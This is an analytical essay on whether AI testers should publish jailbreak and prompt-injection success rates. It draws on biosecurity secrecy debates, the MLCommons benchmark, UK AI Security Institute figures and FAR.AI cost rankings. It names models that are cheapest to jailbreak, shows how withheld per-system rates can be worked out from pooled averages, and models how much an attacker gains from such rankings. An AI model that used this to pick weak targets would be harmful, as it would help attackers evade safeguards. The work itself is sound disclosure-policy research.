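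Esvelt doesn't favour secrecy for everything. His group published its idea for spreading engineered changes through wild populations after outside experts agreed it would be hard to misuse. The method worked slowly, anyone could detect it by sequencing, and defenders could overwrite the first release with a second.

Esvelt's critics say that he is wrong about what holds attackers back. The virologist Angela Rasmussen wrote that there are thousands of virologists but far fewer with the necessary skills. Zach Adelman, a biologist at Texas A&M University, told Undark that the work takes substantial resources even in ideal circumstances, and said that Esvelt's warning sounded like "his typical scare tactics". Milton Leitenberg, a biosecurity expert at the University of Maryland, pointed out that someone who had made a virus would still find it difficult to carry out an attack, and called the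 threat "unbelievably exaggerated".

If these critics are right, fewer people could act on the evidence than Esvelt fears. But the evidence may be more useful to the few who could, because someone who can make only one attempt has the most to lose by choosing badly. The critics' reply is also weaker for jailbreaks, because copying a public prompt takes almost no skill, although using the answer to commit a serious crime may take a great deal.

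Other scientists reply that defenders need this research. In the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* (Lederman and Greenspan, 2024), Neil Greenspan described Esvelt as opposing all experimental work on viruses likely to cause pandemics. Fauci, who led the US government's infectious-disease institute for decades, respectfully disagreed. He said that doing no experiments to predict an outbreak would be "foolhardy", and that scientists and outsiders should weigh the risks and benefits of each experiment. Greenspan added that a tiny mutation can change how a virus behaves, so researchers can't predict everything about it from its relatives.

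Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues (2023) make the same case in *Virology under the Microscope*, on behalf of a large group of virologists. They say that experiments had shown years before COVID-19 that some animal viruses were a danger to people, and that tangible benefits like this often far outweigh the theoretical risks, though they accept that some experiments are not worth the risk. Two members of the group, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), had earlier been more even-handed, writing in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the pandemic had validated some arguments from both camps.

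Someone could accept these replies as a defence of doing the research and still want the results to go only to people who can use them for defence. US officials considered a compromise of this kind in 2011, after researchers had made a deadly animal virus spread more easily in the laboratory. A government advisory board first recommended that two journals publish the papers without the details that could enable misuse (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of one revised paper and 12 to 6 for the other.

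*One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports that the board had come to think the work was less dangerous than it first seemed. There was also no good international mechanism for getting the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job, according to Ken Berns, a board member. AI testers have found it easier to share withheld details. FAR.AI, for example, handles applications for its unredacted report itself.

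Even the board's more cautious plan, which withheld the instructions, would have let the journals announce that the experiment had succeeded. On Esvelt's view, this protects the wrong information whenever skilled readers can work out the method for themselves, because they lack only the knowledge that it works.

### What nobody can take back

Publishing an attack success rate can't be undone, so a tester who is unsure whether to publish and expects to learn more soon has a reason to wait. The tester can still publish the number after learning, for example, whether the developer has a fix.

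The problem gets worse as more people are able to publish. Esvelt writes that a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard irretrievably. Suppose ten testers independently obtain the same result, which would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A tester who is inclined to publish therefore has a reason to find out first why others with the same result have kept quiet.

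Waiting also causes harm that nobody can undo. A hospital that buys an unsafe system during the delay may be stuck with it for years. Success rates also go out of date, unlike instructions for making a weapon. Once a developer has repaired its safeguards, the old figure no longer describes the product. Rates for downloaded models last longer because those models stay as they were, and so does the general lesson that a certain family of attacks tends to work.

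People who favor withholding the numbers also argue that the harm could be severe. Suppose publishing a success rate adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 the publication will cause no such attack, so a tester who has published many such figures without incident has learned very little about the risk.

The same problem affects Leitenberg's reply that, after two decades of costly preparation, the "real bioterrorists" still haven't made a single thing. If the chance of a major attack were 3% a year, twenty years without one would still be slightly more likely than not. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help as a credible concern,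 though this doesn't show that publishing success rates would add to the risk.

Severity alone can't justify withholding a rate because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure in both directions. If publishing the rate embarrasses a developer into fixing a vulnerability that a terrorist would have used, it saves the same 100,000 people. Someone who wants to withhold the rate still has to show that it would help attackers more than defenders. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend estimating how much new information would help each side, then disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad actors. For a success rate, that could mean giving it to the developer, governments and large customers without publishing it.

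### How much applies to a bare number

Most of these arguments are about research that contains much more than a success rate. The table shows how far each one applies when the attack is already known and the publication adds only that rate.

| Argument for withholding | Does it apply to a bare rate? |
|---|---|
| It picks out one method or target from many | Yes, if the rate is for a named method or product |
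| It helps people who can use a finding but not make it | Mostly where testing is expensive or dangerous |
| "Someone else will publish it" is no excuse | Yes |
| Credible evidence is what the attacker lacks | Yes, if the attacker can't safely test the attack |
| Nobody can take it back | Partly, because many rates go out of date |
| The harm could be rare but very severe | Only if attackers gain more than defenders |

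Publishing success rates helps fewer attackers with jailbreaks than with other techniques, because anyone who can run a jailbreak can also try it a few times to see how well it works. The numbers still help people who could have tested it but wouldn't have bothered, or who feared getting caught. Prompt injection has more attackers who would benefit, since they may not have access to the victim's AI agent and a failed attempt could alert somebody.

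Esvelt's argument is the only one about evidence from the start, and it depends heavily on the attacker being unable to experiment. Nobody can quietly test a pandemic, whereas someone with a jailbreak can find out within minutes whether a model will answer a forbidden question.

That person can't easily find out whether the answer is correct, and most published success rates, including FAR.AI's, don't help with this. A study that reported how often experts confirmed a model's instructions were accurate would come much closer to the evidence that Esvelt fears. Testers who accept his argument should therefore be more careful about publishing rates of verified, usable answers than rates of compliance.

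The attention hazard applies here with the least change. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that a public jailbreak written for one model still worked, unaltered, on its successor. Readers learned where an existing method still worked, though they got no new one. The developer needed to know this too, but FAR.AI could have told it privately. Telling the public as well has to be justified by what customers would do with the news, or by the pressure it would put on a developer that had ignored a private warning.

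## The case for publishing only coarse numbers

Testers can publish success rates as averages, which show how well safeguards work in general, and perhaps which products do better overall, but not which product is most likely to help with a particular crime. Supporters of this approach accept that a detailed table could guide an attacker, but they think customers and governments need some public evidence.

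MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, holds a version of this position. When it released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026, it explained in unusual detail why it left out some of the results.

### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They ranked candidates by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per company in each of two size classes. Three are small enough to run fairly cheaply, and five are larger.

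The team took 264 harmful requests from an existing safety test, 24 for each of 11 categories of harm ("hazards"). It tested every system on each original request, then on versions rewritten with known jailbreaks. It built 12 attacks but reported results for only 11, because its automated judge couldn't properly assess the answers to the other one. Every attack came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so the benchmark covers only techniques that somebody had already described.

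Across all systems and hazards, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. These rates don't show how often harmful requests succeed in general, because the team chose requests that most systems refused but at least two had answered unsafely in an earlier screening.

| Hazard (all eight systems pooled) | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack |
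|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The systems refused plain requests about violent crime and weapons most reliably, but the attacks removed most of that advantage. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks had the most refusal behaviour to get around on these hazards.

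The average conceals large differences between systems. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when asked plainly. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given disguised answers that the judge misread.

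### What MLCommons held back

MLCommons published an overall grade and a resilience gap for each named system. It also published rates for each hazard and each category of attack, pooled across the eight systems. It withheld each system's rates by hazard and by category of attack. It also withheld the names of the specific attacks, the rewritten requests and the code. Authorised auditors and researchers can see this material under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks.

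MLCommons had been more cautious a year earlier. It tested 39 text systems for version 0.5 of the benchmark and named none of them in the results, though it planned to identify systems in version 1.0. The results showed that 35 of the 39 got lower grades under attack, but customers couldn't look up a particular product.

Some of the secrecy is aimed mainly at developers rather than criminals. If developers knew the exact attacks, they could train their models to refuse only those, which would raise their scores without making the models much safer. For the same reason, MLCommons doesn't say which models make up its automated judge.

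For the rest, Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each result by the worst realistic harm it could lead to, rather than the harm they expected. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the content had any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether a lack of information or something else was holding those attackers back.

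An AI model that explains how to make a weapon could greatly help someone who has the materials but not the knowledge, but it adds little for someone who already has the knowledge and can't get the materials. A success rate can only point attackers to a system that might supply the knowledge, so the case for pooling the rates also depends on attackers being unable or unwilling to find that system themselves.

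It is doubtful that pooling does much to protect these eight open-weight systems. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so an attacker with modest skills may not need a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues, however, see open weights as a reason for more care, because nobody can patch the models centrally. Pooling would probably protect more if MLCommons applied it to closed systems, which it plans to test in later versions.

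### Weapons and child sexual exploitation

Maple and colleagues looked most closely at two hazards and reached different conclusions. Indiscriminate weapons could cause catastrophic harm that would be hard to contain, and the team thinks a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back. It expects never to publish anything more detailed on this hazard than a rate pooled across all systems in a benchmark.

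MLCommons expects to publish each system's results for child sexual exploitation in future versions, even though this is the only one of the 11 hazards whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised it that these results would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. Experts in Europe and North America reviewed its approach to this hazard.

The difference therefore comes from who could use the numbers, not just from how bad the crime is. A child-protection organisation that knows which system produces this material could presumably warn investigators, or press the developer and the websites that host the model. An offender could use the same figure to choose a system, and Maple and colleagues don't say how they weighed that risk against the benefit. Nor do they report asking people who work to prevent weapons attacks, such as counter-terrorism police, whether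 they would want a named system's rate. Those people might well prefer to get it privately.

Pooling the weapons results hides from buyers how much the systems differ. A pooled rate of 17.85% could mean that all eight systems failed about 18% of the time, or that two failed 71% of the time and the other six never did. A company about to build a product on one of these systems would want to know which is closer to the truth. The system's overall grade helps somewhat, but a system can do well overall and badly on weapons.

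### Margins of error

One MLCommons member organisation argued that results this sensitive must be accurate, and proposed publishing a named system's rate on a hazard only with a margin of error. MLCommons adopted the condition. Version 1.0 can't provide one, so the consortium withheld those rates for all 11 hazards, including defamation and intellectual property, where the rates wouldn't help a terrorist.

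The small number of requests is part of the difficulty. Each system received 24 requests per hazard, each in 11 attack versions, for a total of about 264 answers. If the answers were independent, a rate of 18% would have a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. But 11 versions of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together to some extent. If they always did, the team would in effect have only 24 observations, and the margin would be about 15 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so a ten-point difference between two named systems could easily be chance.

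The automated judge adds errors that are harder to quantify. It wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a sample that people had labelled. That is about twice the share of all answers it flagged in the attacked part of the benchmark, so the sample's error rate can't simply be applied to the benchmark. The judge also gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Maple and colleagues say any margin they could report for now would include uncertainty from the sampling but not from the judge.

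The condition mainly protects developers from unfair rankings and buyers from bad decisions. It does little to stop attackers, who can start with the system that looks weakest and move on if the figure was wrong. More accurate rates would, if anything, help attackers slightly more. That is probably why MLCommons expects to keep weapons results pooled even after it can calculate proper margins of error.

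### What the averages can give away

Pooling doesn't always hide the separate results. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts against each of two systems on each of two hazards, then withholds the four separate results and publishes only the totals in this invented table.

| | Successes on hazard 1 | Successes on hazard 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | withheld | withheld | 120 |
| System B | withheld | withheld | 10 |
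| Total | 90 | 40 | 130 |

Attacks on System B succeeded only ten times in total, so at most ten of the 90 successes on hazard 1 were against System B. The remaining 80 to 90 were against System A, which puts its withheld rate on hazard 1 between 80% and 90%. The same reasoning puts System A's rate on hazard 2 between 30% and 40%, and both of System B's rates between 0% and 10%. An attacker can therefore tell that System A is the easier target for both hazards.

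The general rule is that

successes for one system on one hazard ≥ total for that hazard − total for all the other systems.

In a table of eight systems and 11 hazards, the other systems' totals will usually be larger than the total for any one hazard, in which case the rule reveals nothing. It becomes informative when one system accounts for most of the failures, which is also when an attacker would gain most from knowing which system it is.

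A low rate across several systems can reveal how individual systems performed. In the MLCommons results for plain requests, the 1.56% rate for violent crimes corresponds to three unsafe answers out of 192. At least five of the eight systems therefore gave none, and no system gave more than three in its 24 answers. This does no harm, since the requests contained no jailbreak and the result mostly shows that the systems refused, but it is more than the consortium set out to publish about individual systems.

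Publishing averages repeatedly can also reveal a single system's rate. If eight systems average 18% on a hazard, and a later version drops one of them and reports 10% for the remaining seven, the missing system's rate was 8 × 18 − 7 × 10 = 74%. This works only if everything else stays the same. MLCommons changed the systems, requests, attacks and judge between versions 0.5 and 1.0, so the calculation doesn't work for those two. But MLCommons wants people to be able to compare future versions, and the more it standardises them, the more carefully it will have to check that their averages don't reveal individual rates.

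Testers can reduce the leakage by publishing less exact totals. MLCommons already assigns grades, and its "Good" grade covers any system whose unsafe-answer rate is between half and one and a half times that of a reference system. With only the grades, a reader could work out much less about particular hazards, but buyers would also find it harder to tell two "Good" systems apart.

The pooled results for each attack category can help attackers even if they do no arithmetic. Role-play and template attacks averaged 35.7%, while four other categories averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%. MLCommons doesn't identify the individual attacks, but someone familiar with the field will know several of each kind. Maple and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the systems tested and the judge used, so it may not hold for an attacker's target.

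Other testers may also publish what one tester withholds. Gray Swan reports that attackers broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards at a rate of 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. FAR.AI has also named weak models. MLCommons tested different systems, but its decision to pool their results protects each one only until someone else tests and names it.

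### Leaving out the system's name

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, publishes a different kind of coarse figure. It reports, without naming the system, how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, by which it means one that works across a range of malicious requests.

In its best-known comparison, the UK AI Security Institute reports how long experts needed to get answers to requests about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart, labelled only Model A and Model B. Model A took them ten minutes using a vulnerability that was already public, while Model B took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer, and says it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

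In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) gave two more comparisons. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies mentioned working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't link any of these times to a company. He called time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and Model A took ten minutes because somebody else had already found the weakness.

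The Institute says it leaves out names because it wants to show trends, not compare particular models or developers. It also tests many systems in partnership with the companies that make them, which may be another reason. It keeps the details of its high-risk test tasks secret for a separate reason, to prevent misuse.

An attacker can learn from these figures that a public attack worked quickly on at least one leading system, but not which one. There are only a handful of leading developers, though, so someone with a known jailbreak could try it on each of their models without much trouble. Leaving the system unnamed would protect it better if there were more candidates, or if each attempt took a lot of time or money.

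Withholding the models' names also makes the figures harder for everyone else to interpret. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. But Davies found a tenfold difference between companies' models at about the same time. If Model A and Model B came from different companies, some of the 40-fold difference may reflect differences between the companies rather than progress. Readers could check this if they knew the names.

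### Leaving out the method

A tester can instead name every system and keep the attack private. In September 2025, a researcher building monitors for AI agents noticed that a prompt for generating test data could work as a universal jailbreak after small changes. The researcher reported it to developers where possible and later published the results on an online forum. The results covered 23 named models from seven companies, tested on 179 harmful requests, and some were broken down by type of harm.

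The post names the general techniques, which had all been published already, but doesn't include the prompt or explain how it combines them. It gives the results of removing one component at a time, but identifies the six components only by number. Companies and government institutes can ask for a fuller private report. The researcher had doubts about publishing the success rates too, because naming vulnerable models could direct attackers to them.

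MLCommons did nearly the reverse, publishing detailed results for each system but very little about the attack. Readers can't reproduce the attack from the post, so its success rates help them only if other jailbreaks work on the same models. That isn't always the case, as Grok 4.5 gave this jailbreak only one partly harmful answer, yet FAR.AI found it the cheapest to break of the four models it tested. An attacker who chose a target from the forum post would have avoided Grok 4.5, and a buyer relying on the post might have thought it much safer than it was.

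On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that gave much less detail. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

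The weaknesses were new, so secrecy could keep knowledge of them from attackers, whereas MLCommons was deciding how much to say about techniques already in circulation. The statement is therefore weak evidence for pooling jailbreak rates, though it does show how much a very coarse disclosure can still convey.

Other researchers now know that AI can find such weaknesses and that two teams did so independently, which makes the search look more promising. The statement also narrows the search a little by saying that the findings don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and have nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. The companies don't explain why they withheld the timelines, but a date or duration might have indicated how hard the weaknesses were to find. The UK AI Security Institute publishes that kind of information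 about jailbreaks.

The companies had good reasons to include the reassuring details. People who run computer systems need to know that the replacement standards are sound, and the public needs to know whether there is an immediate threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

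Above all, defenders can act on the statement without knowing which algorithms are weak, because the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards sooner, whichever algorithms are weak. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A company choosing between eight AI models has no such general remedy. A pooled attack success rate may persuade it to add its own safeguards, but it can't avoid the weakest model without knowing which one that is.

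## What a published rate is worth to an attacker who could test the attack

The case for publishing depends heavily on the claim that attackers can find a success rate by trying the attack. Decision theory offers a way to check this claim. It measures the value of a fact by how much better someone expects to do by learning it before they choose. A published rate is worth nothing to an attacker who would do the same thing whatever the rate was. For an attacker who would otherwise have run a test, it is worth at most the time and money the test would have taken.

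### Putting a price on the rate

An attacker gains V if an attack succeeds and loses c by attempting it, where c covers money, effort and the risk of getting caught. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the expected gain from attempting it is pV − c. A rational attacker goes ahead when pV is more than c, and otherwise does nothing and gains 0.

An attacker who doesn't know p has to rely on its average, E[p]. The value of learning p first is

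E[max(0, pV − c)] − max(0, E[p]V − c).

The first term is an informed attacker's expected payoff. This attacker sees the rate and then takes pV − c or nothing, whichever is better, and E averages the results over the rates they thought possible. The second term is the expected payoff of an uninformed attacker, who must make one choice using only the average rate. The difference is never negative because an informed attacker can always ignore the rate.

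If V = 10 and c = 2, an attack has a positive expected gain only if it works more than 20% of the time. The attacker knows the technique and thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 30% or 2%. The average is 16%, so the expected gain is 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 and they don't attack. If a test report then gives the rate as 30%, the expected gain is 3 − 2 = 1, and they attack. If it gives 2%, they still don't attack. Before reading the report, they therefore expect to gain half of 1, or 0.5, compared with 0 if nobody had published it, so the information is worth 0.5 to them.

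Publishing the rate raises the chance of a successful attack from zero to 15%, even though this attacker already knew everything about the technique except how well it worked.

The same report would be worth nothing to many other people. Someone who would gain less than about 6.7 from success won't attack even at 30%, and someone who would gain more than 100 will attack even at 2%, so the report can only change the decisions of people in between. Shevlane and Dafoe expected attackers of middling skill to gain most from a publication, but here attackers of middling motivation gain most. The most determined attackers, who probably worry people most, would attack without knowing the published rate.

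### Testing instead of reading

The attacker in the example could also run a test. If a reliable test costs less than 0.5, it is worth running, so the attacker will learn the rate and make the same decision with or without the report. Publication then saves them only the cost of the test. If the test costs more than 0.5, they won't run it. They won't attack without the report, but they will if it publishes a rate of 30%.

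A reliable test usually takes more than one try. To tell a rate of 30% from a rate of 2%, the attacker might try 20 times and treat two or more successes as a sign of the higher rate. If the tries are independent, the attacker will miss the higher rate less than 1% of the time and mistake the lower rate for it about 6% of the time. For all 20 tries to cost less than 0.5, each must cost less than 0.025, an eightieth of the cost of the attack. That is easy with a jailbreak, because a person can question a model at home and commit the crime later, but impossible when every try is itself an attack on somebody.

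People who can attack repeatedly can get around this by treating their early attacks as the test. A single attack in the example loses 0.4 on average. But if it succeeds, the attacker's belief in the higher rate rises from 50% to about 94%, and the expected gain from each later attack is about 0.8. Making one attack and continuing only if it worked would leave someone with five attacks available slightly ahead, but not someone with four. With more attacks available, it could be worth continuing through more failures before giving up. A published rate would then have less effect on whether they attacked and more on how much they wasted on early attempts.

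### When a published rate deters

Publication can also stop attacks. Suppose the attacker is 80% sure of the higher rate. The average rate is then 24.4%, so without a published rate they would attack and expect to gain 0.44. A published rate of 2% would stop them. An attacker who learns the rate before deciding expects to gain 0.8, so the information is worth 0.8 − 0.44 = 0.36.

The table repeats the calculation for attackers with different levels of confidence. The last column averages over both rates that the test might find.

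| Attacker's confidence that the rate is 30%, not 2% | Attacks without the report? | Value of the report to the attacker | Change in the chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0.10 | +3 points |
| 50% | No | 0.50 | +15 points |
| 64% | No | 0.64 | +19 points |
| 80% | Yes | 0.36 | −0.4 points |
| 95% | Yes | 0.09 | −0.1 points |

A published rate is worth most to someone who is almost ready to attack. It does much more harm by encouraging an attacker than good by deterring one, because the attacks prompted by a high rate succeed 30% of the time, and nearly all the attacks prevented by a low rate would have failed anyway. Deterrence still spares victims the trouble of dealing with failed attacks, but some attackers get caught because their attacks fail. Someone who reads that an attack rarely works can also save the effort and try something else.

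A tester who has measured a 2% success rate can publish it without tempting this attacker. But if testers publish only low rates, the attacker could infer that an unpublished rate is high, which illustrates Bellovin's point that silence can reveal information.

### Choosing among four models

In FAR.AI's tests, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, the cheapest of the four models to break, cost an average of $58. An attacker without a ranking of the models by cost could spend equally on all four and stop when one broke. By the time they had spent $58 on Grok, they would have spent about $232 in total. With the ranking, they would spend only the $58, saving about $174. The saving falls to roughly $130 after allowing for the chance that Gemini 3.1 Pro breaks first.

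The ranking saves more money for attackers who search less efficiently. Timm and colleagues estimate that someone who tests every variant in full, without a quick screening first, would spend $954 to break Grok in the cyber domain. Splitting that search equally among four models would cost $3,816, so the ranking would save nearly $2,900. In biology, where the random search broke none of the four models, the results might lead an attacker to give up or look for a better method.

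Anyone could also get a rough version of the ranking without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues gave the models each of 360 harmful requests ten times in plain form. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. From these results, an attacker could tell that Grok was the weakest but couldn't separate Gemini from the two strong models. A model's general ability is also a poor guide, since Davies found that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

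The saving of less than $200 understates what an attacker gains from the ranking, because it counts only payments for using the models. It leaves out the attacker's time, among other things. The experts in Davies's talk needed from ten minutes to seven hours, depending on the model. If the weakest of four models takes an hour, an expert who divides time equally among them will need four hours, so knowing the ranking saves three. Novices would be slower on every model and would probably save more time.

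Attackers who use software like FAR.AI's would have to build it whichever model they chose, so the ranking doesn't save them that work. But someone who does the software's work by hand wastes more effort on each model that doesn't break than someone who has the software.

Detection could matter far more than either. Companies screen requests, and Claude Fable 5's service blocked all the plain requests before the model generated an answer. If each of the four companies had a 10% chance of noticing an attacker and reporting them to the police, someone who tried all four models would have about a 34% chance of being reported, compared with 10% for someone who went straight to one. If being reported were as bad for them as losing $100,000, avoiding the other three companies would be worth about $24,000. These probabilities are invented, but a cautious attacker could easily value the ranking at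 a hundred times what it saves in usage fees. Even a ban may matter to someone who can't easily open another account.

The formula behind these sums has no term for Bostrom's attention hazard. A person who had never thought of looking for a more permissive model wouldn't have spent $232 searching, so the ranking gives them the idea to look but doesn't save them money.

### First attacks and repeated ones

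How hard it is to test an attack also helps explain an old disagreement about secrecy. Armies hide their defences, while many computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to reconcile the two views using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but one who survives will avoid it next time and can tell friends where it is.

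Swire argues that secrecy protects a defence best when attackers can attack only once, learn little from an attack and can't pass on what they learn, so that each attack is effectively a first attack. Computer attackers are seldom in this position. They can probe a firewall thousands of times from home, and Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on military systems. He also imagines a program with 12 possible ways in, 11 of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy would take a serious risk by trying any of them, but a hacker with plenty of copies could try all 12.

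Someone testing a jailbreak is usually like the hacker with plenty of copies. They learn little from a published refusal rate, because they can see whether the model refuses. Swire points out that hidden surveillance is different, because an intruder can pass a concealed camera many times without learning that it is there. AI companies can also monitor accounts without telling the user. An attacker who gets a harmful answer still doesn't know whether the company has noticed, so they would learn more from a published rate of how often monitoring catches people than from a refusal rate.

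Defenders sometimes want attackers to know how strong a defence is. Swire's example is a high wall, which attackers can see from far away and may decide not to attack. Few people can tell how strong a model's safeguards are without testing them, so publishing a low success rate can deter attackers in the same way.

Swire also doubted that knowledge always spreads quickly among attackers. Network security experts told him that it often spread surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers followed step-by-step scripts they didn't understand. If step 23 failed, they might have no idea why. This weakens the claim that attackers can test a technique for themselves. A novice whose first ten jailbreak attempts fail can't easily tell whether the technique is bad or they are executing it badly. If they had seen a published success rate of 60%, they would know that the technique works and that they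 should keep practising.

Swire's 2001 draft acknowledged that openness can lead defenders to improve a system. By 2004 he had made how much a disclosure helps defenders one of the model's two main variables. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the later version, which divides disclosures into four types.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
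|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: disclose | Public domain: secrecy achieves little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: weigh the two effects | Military: keep secret |

Success rates for jailbreaks could fall into any of the four types, depending on how hard testing is and whether anyone can act on the result. A named rate that attackers can't measure and buyers badly need belongs with information sharing, which is the hardest type to decide.

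When Swire posted the paper to a mailing list for security specialists, some were unimpressed. His *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) mentions that one critic, Dave Aitel, called it "academic fluff". Aitel's more substantial objection was that an attacker can run any program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's system, which the attacker may not be able to access continuously (exchange in Aitel, 2004, *Security & Obscurity*).

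AI systems include examples of both. Anyone can attack a downloaded model as many times as they like, which is the situation Aitel assumed. A company that hosts a model can cut off access to it, and an outsider may have no way to reach an agent that reads a company's internal email except through the attack itself.

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that it is hard in practice to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and Swire agreed. The amount varies between attacks on AI. Someone using a jailbreak sees the model's answer at once, but someone who hides instructions in an email may get no response, and then can't tell whether the agent ignored the instructions, a filter removed them or nobody opened the email.

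### Weaknesses that terrorists might use

Governments face a similar decision about whether to disclose a weakness they find in a power grid or an airport. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) modelled this decision as a contest between a government and terrorists who attack whichever target offers the highest expected benefit. The usual argument for secrecy ignores what everyone else could do with the information. Shapiro and Siegel write that officials had usually reasoned that secrecy must help because terrorists who don't know which targets are weak will choose badly.

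Their simplest case has one target. Publishing its weakness makes the terrorists more likely to know about it, but may also improve the target's defences. Suppose an attack would succeed 50% of the time, and publication would reduce this to 40% while ensuring that the terrorists knew. If they attack whenever they know, publication lowers the risk of a successful attack from 45% to 40% when there was already a 90% chance that they knew, but raises it from 10% to 40% when that chance was only 20%. With these invented figures, the government should publish only if the chance that the terrorists already know is above 80%. A greater improvement in defences lowers that threshold, which falls to 20% if publication would reduce the attack's success rate to 10%.

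Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging whether terrorists know about a weakness by how easily an outsider could observe it. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol, so discussing this reveals little. If the swabs at airport checkpoints missed a certain class of explosives, finding that out would take substantial research, so they would keep the detection standards secret. A jailbreak's existence can be as widely known as the trains, but its success rate is more like a flaw in the swabs, because only people who have run the tests know which products it works on.

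Terrorist groups also see only their own failures. Shapiro and Siegel therefore think that publishing a dataset of foiled plots, though invaluable to researchers, could greatly improve the groups' understanding of why attacks fail. The same point applies to attack success rates, which combine successes with failures. People who share jailbreaks online presumably mention the ones that worked more often than the ones that didn't, so an attacker can know of many successes and still have a poor idea of the rate. A test report may include failures they couldn't have found by reading forums.

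When attackers can choose among several models, strengthening one can divert them to another. If SpaceXAI fixed Grok 4.5 in response to FAR.AI's ranking, the next cheapest of the four models to attack would be Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278. A criminal prepared to spend $58 on attacking Grok would probably spend $278 too. If Google also fixed Gemini, the cheapest remaining attack would cost at least about $14,000 by the method in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. On these figures, the ranking does little to stop determined attackers unless both companies respond.

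Shapiro and Siegel conclude that governments should publish more often than they do, because they expect society to make better use of information than terrorists can. But they accept that some quantities in the decision are "inherently unknowable". Their model also assumes that terrorists either know about a weakness or don't, but a success rate can help someone who already knows about a weakness and underestimates it.

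### Which attacks make the number valuable

Attacks on AI differ greatly in how much a test costs the attacker, and the value of a published rate differs with them.

| Attack | What testing involves | What a published rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a downloaded model | Some computing time, in private | Almost nothing for a competent attacker |
| Jailbreaking a hosted model | Usage fees, some time and a risk of detection | A small saving, or a large one for someone afraid of detection |
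| Prompt injection against a product on sale | Buying the product and building a realistic test | Saves the work of setting up the test |
| Prompt injection against a company's private agent | Attacking the company | Could decide whether to attack |
| Any attack that the attacker can make only once | No real test is possible | Could decide whether to attack |

In the last two cases, the rate's value also depends on how closely the tested system matches the attacker's target. A private agent may have different instructions, permissions and filters from the one in a published test, and the attacker can't check. The published rate still shifts the attacker's estimate, but less than if the systems were the same, so it is often hardest to apply for the attackers who need it most.

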